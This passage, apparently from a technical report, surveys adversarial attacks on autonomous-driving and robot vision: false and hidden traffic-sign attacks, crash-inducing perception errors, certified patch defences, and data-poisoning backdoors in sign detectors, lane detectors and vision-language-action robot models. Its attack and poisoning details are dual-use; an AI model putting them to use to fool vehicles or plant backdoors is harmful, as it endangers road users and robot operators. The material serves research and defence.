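If memory helps false signs, attacks that create them should work better on commercial cars than attacks that hide real signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 97 per cent success on two vehicles with an attack called DiffSign. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce posters that look like graffiti or a logo to people but like a traffic sign to a detector. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car test.

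| | Four-car test | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Hide a real sign | Create a false sign |
| Cars | Four, from a published list of five | Two, unnamed |
| Signs | Stop, 25 mph limit | 5 km/h limit, "Children Crossing" |
| Attacks | Three older attacks, two versions each | One new attack |
| Passes | Three per combination, 90 in all | Ten per scenario |
| Success | 6.67% | 97% |
| Evidence of success | Sign missing from the display | False sign on the display |

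The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ in almost every way. Ma and colleagues give one overall rate, which could come from 29 successes in 30 passes. They cleared each car's memory between runs, so an earlier success couldn't carry over. They didn't try a false stop sign on the commercial vehicles, one of which doesn't recognise stop signs.

The memory probably explains only part of the high rate. In Ma and colleagues' outdoor tests on detectors they ran themselves, the false speed-limit sign worked in more than 96 per cent of frames by day and by night, so it would have fooled most cars even without the memory. The false stop sign worked in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 per cent at night.

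The DiffSign paper used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether a vehicle would act on the false stop sign. The simulated vehicle stopped in all ten runs, but never stopped for earlier attacks, including SIB. The paper attributes the difference to range. In its comparison on YOLOv3, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres and SIB only from about 15, which left the vehicle too little time to respond. DiffSign is also moderately well disguised. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the images contained a real sign, and 41 per cent thought the images were likely to appear in daily life.

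### Why the braking distance matters

In an older simulation study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) had already found that distance could determine whether an attack worked. They tested hiding attacks in a closed loop, where the vehicle's own braking and steering changed what it saw next. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. In the simulator, they randomly deleted detections at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a controller.

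They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The detectors missed the sign in between 5 and 71 per cent of frames, but the vehicle never ran the stop line. The attacks worked mainly from far away, and the detector found the sign again while there was still room to stop. A vehicle braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

A vehicle travelling at 30 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop. With SIB's patch on the sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was reliably following the sign before the vehicle had to brake.

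Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks as SysAdv. Earlier designers had given equal weight to every size at which the sign could appear in the image. From a moving car, the sign stays small for a long time and then grows quickly, and at constant speed the number of frames at each size s is proportional to 1/s². SysAdv used this distribution and left out distances at which the vehicle could no longer stop in time. With SysAdv, the vehicle drove through the stop line in about 70 per cent of runs on average. For FTE's patch against YOLOv5, the share of frames with the sign hidden rose from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent, and violations at 35 mph rose from none to all ten runs.

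This improvement required knowledge of the detector's weights, and the detectors were YOLO versions 2, 3 and 5. The original result of zero also held only for stop signs under the main settings. At 35 mph, a vehicle that brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs about 36 metres to stop, compared with 20 under hard braking, and FTE's original patch worked much better at that longer distance. With gentle braking, the vehicle ran the sign in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another, compared with none under hard braking. An older attack, a pattern printed on a T-shirt that hides the wearer from the detector, caused collisions in about 47 per cent of runs before any redesign.

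Deleting detections at random also treats misses as independent. Real misses tend to cluster, and the tracker in these tests dropped an object after a run of consecutive misses, so the simulation may have understated the danger. But a car that keeps signs in memory until it passes them would be harder to fool than this tracker.

### Crashes from errors that look harmless

Stop-sign attacks show that a detector can do badly while the vehicle drives correctly. A vehicle can also drive badly when its detector scores well. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues studied this case at Five AI, a British company that developed self-driving software. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes their search for perception errors that barely lower standard accuracy scores but still make a planner crash.

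They fed errors directly to the tracker and planner instead of trying to cause them with a patch. They first tuned the system until it had no collisions in each scenario across 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors. Their search then removed one vehicle from the detector's output entirely. If this caused a crash, the search looked for the shortest gap in detection that still caused one. It then restored as many of the missing detections as it could, in slightly wrong positions, without preventing the crash.

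In a left turn across traffic, a single missed detection was enough to cause a crash. The detector's output for that run contained 389 correct detections with an average position error of six centimetres, and it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a widely used benchmark measure. In most of the crashes found, the output scored higher than 99 per cent of the real detector's results on test data. The score averages over every vehicle and every moment, so an error half a second before a collision lowers it no more than an error involving a parked car.

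Such errors seem to be isolated. When Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes to them, the crashes quickly became less frequent while the accuracy scores stayed high. The errors are therefore less likely to happen by chance, and an attacker with a sticker would have great trouble producing one with the necessary precision. But the crashes had not shown up in the 100 random samples, so a developer who tests only with typical errors could easily miss them. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend also searching deliberately for the worst case.

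### How errors spread through the vehicle

*SoK* (2025), a review of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, explains more generally why some errors affect how a vehicle moves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues represent each attack as a chain of errors, with a condition that must hold at every step. The chains are based on expert judgement and contain no probabilities, but they help identify the step at which an attack is likely to fail.

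Tracking can help or hinder an attacker. A tracker keeps following an object through a few missed detections, so an attack that hides something has to work almost continuously. But the tracker also keeps following a false object between detections, so an attack that works in only some frames can have a steady effect. Some attacks target the tracker by shifting an object's box in the same direction for several frames, until the tracker follows a path that the real object never took.

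The next stage, prediction, estimates where each object will be in a few seconds, so a detection error far from the vehicle can still affect how it drives. A false obstacle has to appear near a car to make it brake hard, but Zhang and colleagues explain that attackers struggle to create one within five metres of a modern lidar. They argue that a false vehicle farther away might be enough if it moves towards the car's path. The tracker would follow it, the prediction stage would predict a collision, and the planner would brake. But the false vehicle would have to persist over many frames, and an earlier study found that sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

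Fusion combines several sensors, so a car's lidar may still detect an object that a patch has hidden from its camera. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with fusion. Attacks can also defeat fusion. One team 3D-printed a traffic cone that neither the camera nor the lidar detected, and another changed only the lidar data but chose the affected region so that the lidar data outweighed the camera data.

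Fusion may also be less common in sign recognition than in obstacle detection. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the manuals and websites of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source besides the camera. A map could serve as a second source, because it would still list a stop sign that a sticker had hidden. A map couldn't have helped the cars on the rooftop, where the signs were temporary.

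At the planning stage, the effect of a detection error depends on the situation. A missed stop sign does no harm at an empty junction. A false obstacle only delays a car on a quiet street but could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. An attack can also delay the vehicle's reaction rather than make it mislabel an object. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe one called SlowTrack, which floods the tracker with false boxes until the vehicle reacts too late. It caused crashes in 95 per cent of attempts.

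### Driving models with fewer stages

All these safeguards depend on the vehicle having separate stages. An end-to-end driving model uses a single network to turn camera images into steering and speed, so it has no separate tracker to fill gaps and no list of objects to check against a map. Zhang et al. and Sadeghi et al. both exclude such systems from their analyses.

The taxonomy includes several attacks on end-to-end steering models that made a simulated or real vehicle leave its path. In one, false lines painted on the road at a bend or junction sent the car the wrong way. In another, the vehicle steered towards a printed patch at the roadside and hit something. A third used a pattern on a billboard to make the car leave the road. All of these patterns affected the steering directly, so they didn't need to hide an object or make a false one appear.

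A wrong steering command doesn't always lead to a crash. Once the vehicle turns, its camera captures the adversarial pattern from a new angle, and the next command may correct the mistake. The pattern has to keep fooling the model along the path the wrong commands produce, so a closed-loop test is more informative than a count of wrong steering angles on recorded video.

The taxonomy's search ended in January 2024, and its examples are mostly small networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. Newer driving models are much larger and often use several cameras and a history of earlier frames, which could reduce the effect of a brief error, much as a tracker does. It is hard to infer from the older results whether they do so reliably under attack. When such a model fails, testers may also find the fault harder to locate, because there may be no bounding boxes or tracks to inspect.

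## How much protection do robust training and certified defences give?

A developer who attacks a stop-sign detector before release will almost certainly find changes that fool it. The developer can then retrain the model on attacked images, or run it many times with different parts of the image hidden and combine the answers in a way that provably defeats some adversarial patches. Researchers have tested both defences mainly on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, so the results apply only partly to detectors.

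### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on images as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the limit:

w* = the w that minimises the sum, over all (x, y) in D, of the largest L(f_w(x + δ), y) with every |δ_i| ≤ ε

Adversarial training puts one search inside another. For each batch of images, the program holds the weights fixed and runs projected gradient descent to find a damaging change δ for each image. It then holds those changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It must search again for the next batch because the new weights have different weak points. With ten search steps, each batch takes about eleven times as much computing as in ordinary training. The inner search can also miss the most damaging changes, so a model that resists every change found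 during training may still fail against a better search.

The linear model described earlier helps explain why adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a faint texture makes some pixels two brightness levels brighter on stop signs than on other signs. An ordinary model can use this cue. An attacker allowed to shift each pixel by four levels can reverse it, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore it, even on unaltered images where it would help.

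### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked strong at first but failed against attacks designed for them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, defensive distillation. In its designers' tests on one network, distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to under 0.5 per cent. It did this by shrinking the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of 10^30. Computers often round numbers that small to zero, which leaves the attacker's search with no direction to follow.

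However, images that fool the network still existed, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later found them by using the network's raw scores, which the last step turns into probabilities. An attack like this, whose designer knows the defence and works around it, is called an adaptive attack. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) cites another paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

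Part of the trouble was that each team chose the attacks for testing its own defence. AutoAttack, a standard test suite from 2020, removes that choice. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four. One of the attacks uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them. RobustBench publicly ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These scores are still upper bounds, because an attack designed for one model might lower its accuracy further.

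### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images, but not how well an ordinary model would have done. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison for 186 robust models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1 per cent on clean images and 46.7 per cent under attack, with a limit of 4/255. The most robust one scored 78.8 per cent clean and 62.1 per cent under attack. The best ordinary model scored 91.0 per cent on clean images. (Bunzel's chart captions give 93.58 per cent for the ordinary reference, and ranges of 26–64 per cent under attack and 50–84 per cent clean for the robust models, which don't quite match the tables.)

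The best ordinary models often have newer or larger designs, so comparing robust models with them overstates the cost of the training itself. Bunzel therefore also looked up the published accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture:

| Images | Limit per pixel | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
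| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because Bunzel found an ordinary model with the same architecture for each of the 30 robust models. For most of the CIFAR models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture. On ImageNet, the robust models' clean accuracy ranged from 20.5 points below the ordinary model's to 0.4 points above it. The ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe, so a developer who would otherwise train one with current methods might lose more than 8.5 points by choosing a robust model. The loss has probably shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6 per cent on clean images, and those from 2024, the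 newest in the comparison, averaged 77.4.

Whether robust training is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. An ordinary counterpart to the average robust ImageNet model would score about 81.6 per cent on clean images and, like most ordinary models, close to zero under attack. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 15 per cent of the images. A delivery robot will encounter a far smaller share of altered signs, so the case for robust training depends on mistakes on attacked images causing much more harm than ordinary ones. This is plausible if an attacker can choose the junction where the robot misreads a sign.

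These figures apply to faint changes across the whole image. A patch makes large changes to a small area, and training against one kind of attack may not help much against another. The benefit can be narrow even among printed patterns. For example, training on an earlier road poster gave only partial protection against AdvRoad.

### Does more training data help?

A company might hope to avoid this cost by collecting more photographs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They fitted this line to the average attack success rate, in per cent:

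success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log10(number of training images)

Ten times as much training data is associated with a rate about 3.2 points lower. Across the full 18,000-fold range of data, the line drops only from about 36 to 23 per cent. A model with ten times as many parameters had a rate about 13.4 points lower. The larger models also tended to have more training data, and the formula doesn't separate the two effects, so model size may account for some of the 3.2 points.

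Data quality also seemed to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset and had a success rate of 10.3 per cent. Two SigLIP models did slightly worse, although they were trained on roughly 155 times as many images.

Zimmerli and colleagues used noise, coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. They didn't optimise any of these against a particular model, so the results don't measure how much extra data helps against a worst-case search. They also fine-tuned three models on images covered with geometric masks. The models generalised to new mask shapes but not to new colours, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train against a sample of likely stickers.

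### Hiding the patch with masks

A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. For patch attacks, the limit is usually one square patch up to a certain size, with any pattern and anywhere in the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such a defence by covering parts of the image with blank squares, or masks, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch.

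A patch that covers 2 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. PatchCleanser's usual setting has six mask positions in each direction, 36 in total. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k positions, the spacing s and mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

Here s is 33 and m is 64. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch that sticks out of one mask fits entirely inside the next. The software then works as follows:

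1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, keep it in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting answers match the first, return that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

To certify a labelled clean image, the developer checks whether the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. If it does, the three steps will return the right label no matter what patch within the limit an attacker adds.

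The proof starts from M, the mask that hides the patch. The attacked and clean images are identical when M is applied, so the classifier labels the attacked image correctly under M. The first step can't return a wrong answer, because the answer under M would disagree with it. The second step can't either, because adding M as the second mask removes the patch and restores the right label, so a wrong minority answer fails the test. If the majority is wrong, the answer under M is in the minority. It passes the test because every second mask is added to an image with no visible patch, so the software returns the right label before it reaches the third step.

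The check takes a lot of computation. Certifying one image requires 666 runs of the classifier, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of the 630 pairs of masks (36 × 35 / 2). During operation, a clean image usually needs only the first 36 runs, but an attacked one may need hundreds. At ten frames a second, even 36 runs a frame means 360 runs a second. Using nine masks would cut the full check to 45 runs, but each mask would have to be 96 pixels wide and would hide 18 per cent of the image, often including the object itself.

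On ImageNet, against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9 per cent and a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent. The certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because no patch within the limit can cause a mistake on those images. On about another 22 per cent, the defence gives the right answer without an attack but can't guarantee it under one. The clean accuracy is about one percentage point below that of the same classifier without the defence, a much smaller loss than in adversarial training. However, the two methods defend against different attacks, and PatchCleanser needs far more computation every time the model runs.

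### A single round of masks

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use only one round of masking. They place the masks so that six of them hide any allowed patch completely. If the masked images give different answers, the software looks for a label that appears exactly six times and returns it. If it finds none, it returns the majority label. The table gives their ImageNet results for both defences, using the same type of classifier, which scores 84.8 per cent without a defence:

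| Patch, share of image | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | CertMask, clean | CertMask, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 84.5% | 74.0% |

CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. CertMask therefore needs less computation for a given number of masks, but it may need many more masks. With the 48-pixel masks that Lyu and colleagues used against 2 per cent patches, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 runs.

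The two certified columns may not measure the same thing either. The theorems in *CertMask* prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the returned label is right. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the right label, and the attacker's pattern leaves the right label on one other masked image but produces the same wrong label on all the rest. The right label appears seven times, so the rule about six doesn't apply, and the software returns the majority label, which is wrong. Such a pattern might be very hard to make, but a certificate has to rule it out.

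One round of masks can support the weaker guarantee that the software will warn of an attack. If a clean image gets the right label under every mask, any patch that causes a wrong answer also makes the answers disagree, because the mask that hides the patch restores the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to harder images with a method called HiCert. Its example is a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads as 100 km/h under some masks. A patch hidden by one of those masks could make every answer 100 km/h, so a check for disagreement would miss the attack.

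HiCert therefore also warns when the model has low confidence in its answer on any masked copy of the image. It certifies an image if every wrong answer on masked copies of the clean image has confidence below a chosen threshold. When a mask hides the patch, the attacker can't raise the model's confidence in its answer, so a wrong answer there still triggers the warning. On ImageNet with a 2 per cent patch, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 points, compared with 9.1 for the best earlier method.

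A higher threshold certifies more images but causes more false alarms, and at the maximum setting the software warns about every image. The robot also needs a safe response to a warning. As Xiang and colleagues point out, an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose, which is a problem for a machine with no human to take over. For example, one sticker could strand a delivery robot that waits at the kerb after every warning.

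### Certificates for detectors

A patch can hide one object from a detector and leave the rest visible, so researchers certify each object separately. *DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first general method for provably resisting patches that hide objects. The method certified only about 30 per cent of objects in the standard VOC dataset and 10 per cent in COCO, even against a patch covering 1 per cent of the image and placed far from the object.

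*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) raised these shares by two to six times, with a loss of about 1 per cent in clean performance. The method draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out a different side each time. If a line misses the patch, one of the two partial images doesn't contain the patch, whatever its shape or size. The detector can often still find the object in that partial image.

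The software must then merge many boxes for the same object without letting the attacker interfere. It discards a box from a half-image if a box from the full image covers more than a share τ of it. An attacker might try to exploit this by creating a misleading box in the full image that absorbs the good one. The certificate allows for that by requiring

(τ × area of the good box − area of the good box outside the object) / area of the object > T

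Suppose the good box lies entirely within a stop sign and covers 60 per cent of it, and τ is 0.8. Any box that replaces it must cover at least 0.8 × 60 = 48 per cent of the sign. The developer repeats this check for every allowed patch position. If a good enough box exists for every position, the final output always includes a box that has the right class and covers more than a share T of the object.

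That may be enough to make a robot react to a sign, but a box around half a pedestrian gives a poor estimate of the pedestrian's position. The certificate also covers only attacks that hide objects. ObjectSeeker keeps extra boxes from the half-images, including false ones, so a patch that creates a false stop sign can still succeed. For a car that remembers signs, a false sign may well be more dangerous than a hidden one.

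Identifying only which kinds of object are present is a simpler problem. Jacob and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and apply PatchCleanser to it. On clean COCO images, this lowered average precision from 91.1 to 85.3. With a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, the certified score was 44.9. They suggest that the large drop is partly due to small objects, which a mask can easily cover. With a patch covering 32 per cent, the score was close to zero.

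### What lies outside the limit

A certificate for a patch covering 2 per cent of the image gives no guarantee against a larger one, and a printed object takes up more of the image as the robot approaches. With a focal length of 700 pixels and an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a poster one metre square covers 2 per cent of the image at about five metres. The certificate could therefore apply to the poster at ten metres but not at three.

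Certifying a model against several patches is harder than certifying it against one. PatchCleanser can handle two patches with extra masks, but these masks hide more of the image and require more model runs. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that two leading methods couldn't certify any 224-by-224-pixel images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

These proofs also assume that the attack stays inside the patch. Glare from a projector can spread across the image, and camera software that compresses or resizes a picture can blend the edge of a patch into nearby pixels. Certificates for labels and boxes don't cover distance estimates, so they offer no protection against the striped patterns that cause errors in stereo cameras.

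The certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent was measured on one set of test photographs. At night or in fog, the classifier will probably make more mistakes on masked images, so fewer images will qualify for certification. The developer can't certify a new street scene in the same way, because the check requires the correct label. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and make no guarantee about individual images after deployment.

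### Certifying images that already have a patch

MRCert tries to provide such a guarantee after deployment. The earlier checks can't, even when they don't need a label, because they require the predictions on the masked images to match the prediction on the unmasked one. When an attack succeeds, the mask that hides the patch restores the right label, so the predictions no longer match.

If an image fails this first check, MRCert looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same no matter how three more are added. If it finds one, it can prove that the defence would give the same answer for every image that differs from this one by a single allowed patch. Those images include the clean original, so the answer is the same as it would have been without an attack. It may still be wrong if the model is wrong about the clean image. The proof also assumes that the input is either clean or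 a clean image with one patch within the limit.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs. Of those on which the attack worked, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1 per cent with 16-pixel patches and 24.8 per cent with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a newer relative of PatchCleanser, certified none. It correctly labelled more of the images with 32-pixel patches, 62.2 per cent compared with MRCert's 49.0, but did not indicate which labels to trust. PatchCURE also certifies more clean images with a 32-pixel patch limit, 53.4 per cent compared with MRCert's 39.5.

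MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. That is about 2.4 seconds per image, in which a delivery robot at walking pace travels more than three metres.

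## How does poisoned training data plant a hidden behaviour?

Adversarial training and masking both use the developer's images and labels without checking them for tampering. An attacker who can change some of them before training can directly teach the model a wrong answer and choose what triggers it.

### What poisoning can aim at

Data poisoning can make a model worse in general, make it wrong about particular inputs, or plant a backdoor. As an example of the first kind, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculated the most damaging way to alter the labels of 50 of the 320 records in a diabetes dataset. With those changes, the training loss swung up and down instead of settling, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

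Targeted poisoning is a less noticeable attack that makes a model fail on a specific input. For example, an attacker might want the delivery robot to misread the stop sign outside one shop but read every other sign correctly. Nobody has to alter that sign later, but the attacker has to know in advance roughly what the robot's camera will see there.

With a backdoor, the attacker can put off that decision, because they can place the trigger on any sign at any time and remove it afterwards.

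### A yellow note on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were among the first to study backdoors in neural networks. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a model, then tests it on private images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. Gu and colleagues point out that this check would expose an earlier attack, which poisoned 10 per cent of the data and made a model misclassify one class 99 per cent of the time.

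"BadNets" describes an attack designed to pass accuracy tests on clean images. The researchers added training images that carried a trigger and a false label, first with handwritten digits and then with American traffic signs. One trigger was a yellow Post-it note, which made the trained classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

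The backdoor also partly carried over to a new task. After the American classifier was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 25 per cent lower on average when the trigger was in the picture. This result is weaker than the first because the attacker can't choose which mistakes the model makes. But a company that retrained the model on only unpoisoned Swedish photographs could still end up with one that reacts to the trigger.

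### Why the model learns the trigger

Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs of stop signs, and an attacker has put a yellow square on 100 of them and labelled those 100 as speed-limit signs. A model that ignores the square has no general rule for separating the two groups, so it can do no better than give "speed limit" a score of 0.01 on every stop sign. With the negative-logarithm loss, each correctly labelled photograph then adds about 0.01 to the total and each poisoned one about 4.6. The poisoned photographs are 1 per cent of the set but account for 82 per cent of the remaining loss.

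Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, and a filter that responds to yellow squares removes nearly all of the loss on the poisoned images. The square doesn't appear in clean photographs, so relying on it doesn't reduce accuracy on them. If the attacker had mislabelled 100 stop signs at random, the model would have had to memorise each one separately. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a second network that detects only the trigger and overrides the first network when it is present. The attacker can't add a second network to the customer's design, but training can find weights that let a single network do both jobs.

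Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, worked out how the effect grows with the number of poisoned examples. The mathematics applies to kernel ridge regression, a simpler method that serves as a model of very wide neural networks. If m nearly identical poisoned examples carry the attacker's label y, the output for an input with the trigger moves by

k₀ × y × m / (nλ + k × m)

Here n is the size of the training set, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that discourages the model from fitting individual examples too closely. The term k₀ is the similarity between the poisoned examples and the new input, and k is the similarity of the poisoned examples to one another. If k₀ and k are both about 1, n is 10,000 and λ is 0.001, ten poisoned examples produce half the maximum effect and 90 produce nine-tenths of it. The formula assumes that the poisoned examples dominate the output near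 the trigger, which is roughly true when the trigger is distinctive.

Something similar happens in deep networks. Granziol poisoned 1 per cent of a standard set of small images and examined the last internal layer of a network trained on it. When pictures from nine different classes had the trigger, their representations in that layer were close together and near those of the class the attacker had chosen.

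### Making objects vanish, change or appear

An attacker who poisons an object detector's training data can alter bounding boxes as well as class labels. Changing the class label of objects that carry the trigger teaches the detector to misclassify such objects. Deleting their boxes teaches it to treat them as background, and adding a box around a trigger in an empty part of the scene teaches it to report an object that isn't there.

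Some attacks do not change the labels. One of these, Align, puts triggers on empty parts of the training images, so that the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. At run time, the detector may then ignore a real object that has the trigger on it.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that such attacks work less well than earlier papers suggested. The usual measure of a class-changing attack counts a success whenever the detector reports the false class. On COCO, the older BadDet attack reached 99 per cent by this measure on all three detectors tested. But in 45 to 76 per cent of cases, the detector also reported the true class in a second box on the same object. A robot that receives both "speed limit" and "stop" for one sign might well still treat it as a stop sign.

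Poisoning more images didn't reliably stop detectors from reporting an object's true class. When Dunnett and colleagues poisoned 100 per cent of the eligible images, the detectors FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported some true classes. For attacks that make objects vanish, higher poisoning rates made the attack modestly more effective but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, which a buyer would notice.

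BadDet+ changes the training program as well as the data. It poisons half of the training images and adds a penalty to the loss whenever a box over an object with the trigger keeps a high score for the true class. The attacker must therefore control the training, as a hired training service would.

The physical evidence comes from photographs of real traffic signs with a blue square attached as the trigger. The table shows how often each attack hid the sign or changed its class when the trigger was in the same place on the sign as in training. Figures in brackets show how often the detector also reported the true class.

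| Detector | Sign hidden, best earlier attack | Sign hidden, BadDet+ | Class changed, BadDet | Class changed, BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 15.4% | 59.6% | 79.8% (81.2%) | 85.2% (44.4%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 7.7% | 62.0% | 94.1% (99.0%) | 89.8% (26.8%) |
| DINO | 70.3% | 85.2% | 79.8% (22.2%) | 81.5% (18.5%) |
| YOLOv5 | 50.7% | 65.6% | 82.1% (21.8%) | 67.7% (30.9%) |

On digital images with the trigger pasted in, BadDet+ hid between 93 and 98 per cent of signs, so the attack loses some of its effect in the physical world. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable against detectors. That is fair for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but less so for the other two detectors. On YOLOv5, the older attack, which needs no control over training, was better than BadDet+ at changing a sign's class, so the general conclusion offers little reassurance about a delivery robot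 built on a YOLO model.

A trigger also has to work wherever it appears in the picture. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of another design, DETR, with a trigger that was always in the top-left corner. With a 50-pixel trigger in that corner, the attack worked up to 87 per cent of the time. They then trained with smaller triggers and tested them at 144 positions across the image, where average success was only about 4 per cent. To fix this, they used a mug as the trigger and trained with pictures of it from several angles, at different sizes and in different places. If an attacker supplies only a few nearly identical poisoned photographs, the backdoor may work only in scenes that closely resemble them.

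### Mud and traffic cones

A blue square on a sign looks odd to anyone who inspects the training photographs. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used triggers that belong on a road, either a patch of brown mud or a traffic cone. They used an image generator to add each trigger to the scene where the gradient showed the lane detector was most sensitive. The labels for these images trained the model to miss the lane lines, shift them sideways by 60 pixels or rotate them by nine degrees.

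With 10 per cent of the training images poisoned, the mud trigger had average success rates of 67 to 76 per cent on four lane detectors trained on CULane, a large collection of mostly urban driving scenes. On TuSimple, a smaller set of motorway images, the rates were 81 to 95 per cent. Ordinary accuracy on CULane fell by between 0.8 and 3.1 points. Choosing the trigger's position carefully helped only modestly. When Liao and colleagues tried random positions on two of the detectors, average success fell by about three points on one and seven on the other.

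They also photographed real cones on closed roads by day and night. On 100 of these pictures, the attack that shifts the lanes had a success rate of 57 per cent, which fell to between 45 and 49 per cent when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions. For this attack, the rate counts points along the lane lines rather than whole pictures. Nobody drove a car with the poisoned model, and a steering system that smooths lane positions over several frames might correct some of the error.

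Natural triggers such as mud and cones already appear on roads, so they can activate a backdoor by accident, which makes it more likely to be noticed. Liao and colleagues therefore chose triggers that look distinctive enough to be rare in unpoisoned images.

### Five demonstrations in five hundred

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers adapt these models with demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly, often under a person's remote control. A poisoned demonstration can teach the model a whole sequence of actions. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is an extra object on the table, such as a cup. The robot receives its usual instruction, such as to move a bowl, but instead picks up the cup and puts it on a plate.

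This is harder than causing a single wrong label, because the robot has to approach the cup, grasp it, lift it, release it and leave it standing. If each of the five stages worked 80 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only about 33 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the demonstrations with poisoned ones, five out of 500 in one set of tasks. Across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2 per cent of trials with the trigger present. Without the trigger, success at ordinary tasks was 3.8 percentage points lower than the published figures for unpoisoned models. With the same share of poisoned data, the better of two earlier attacks made the robot complete the attacker's task 15.5 per cent of the time.

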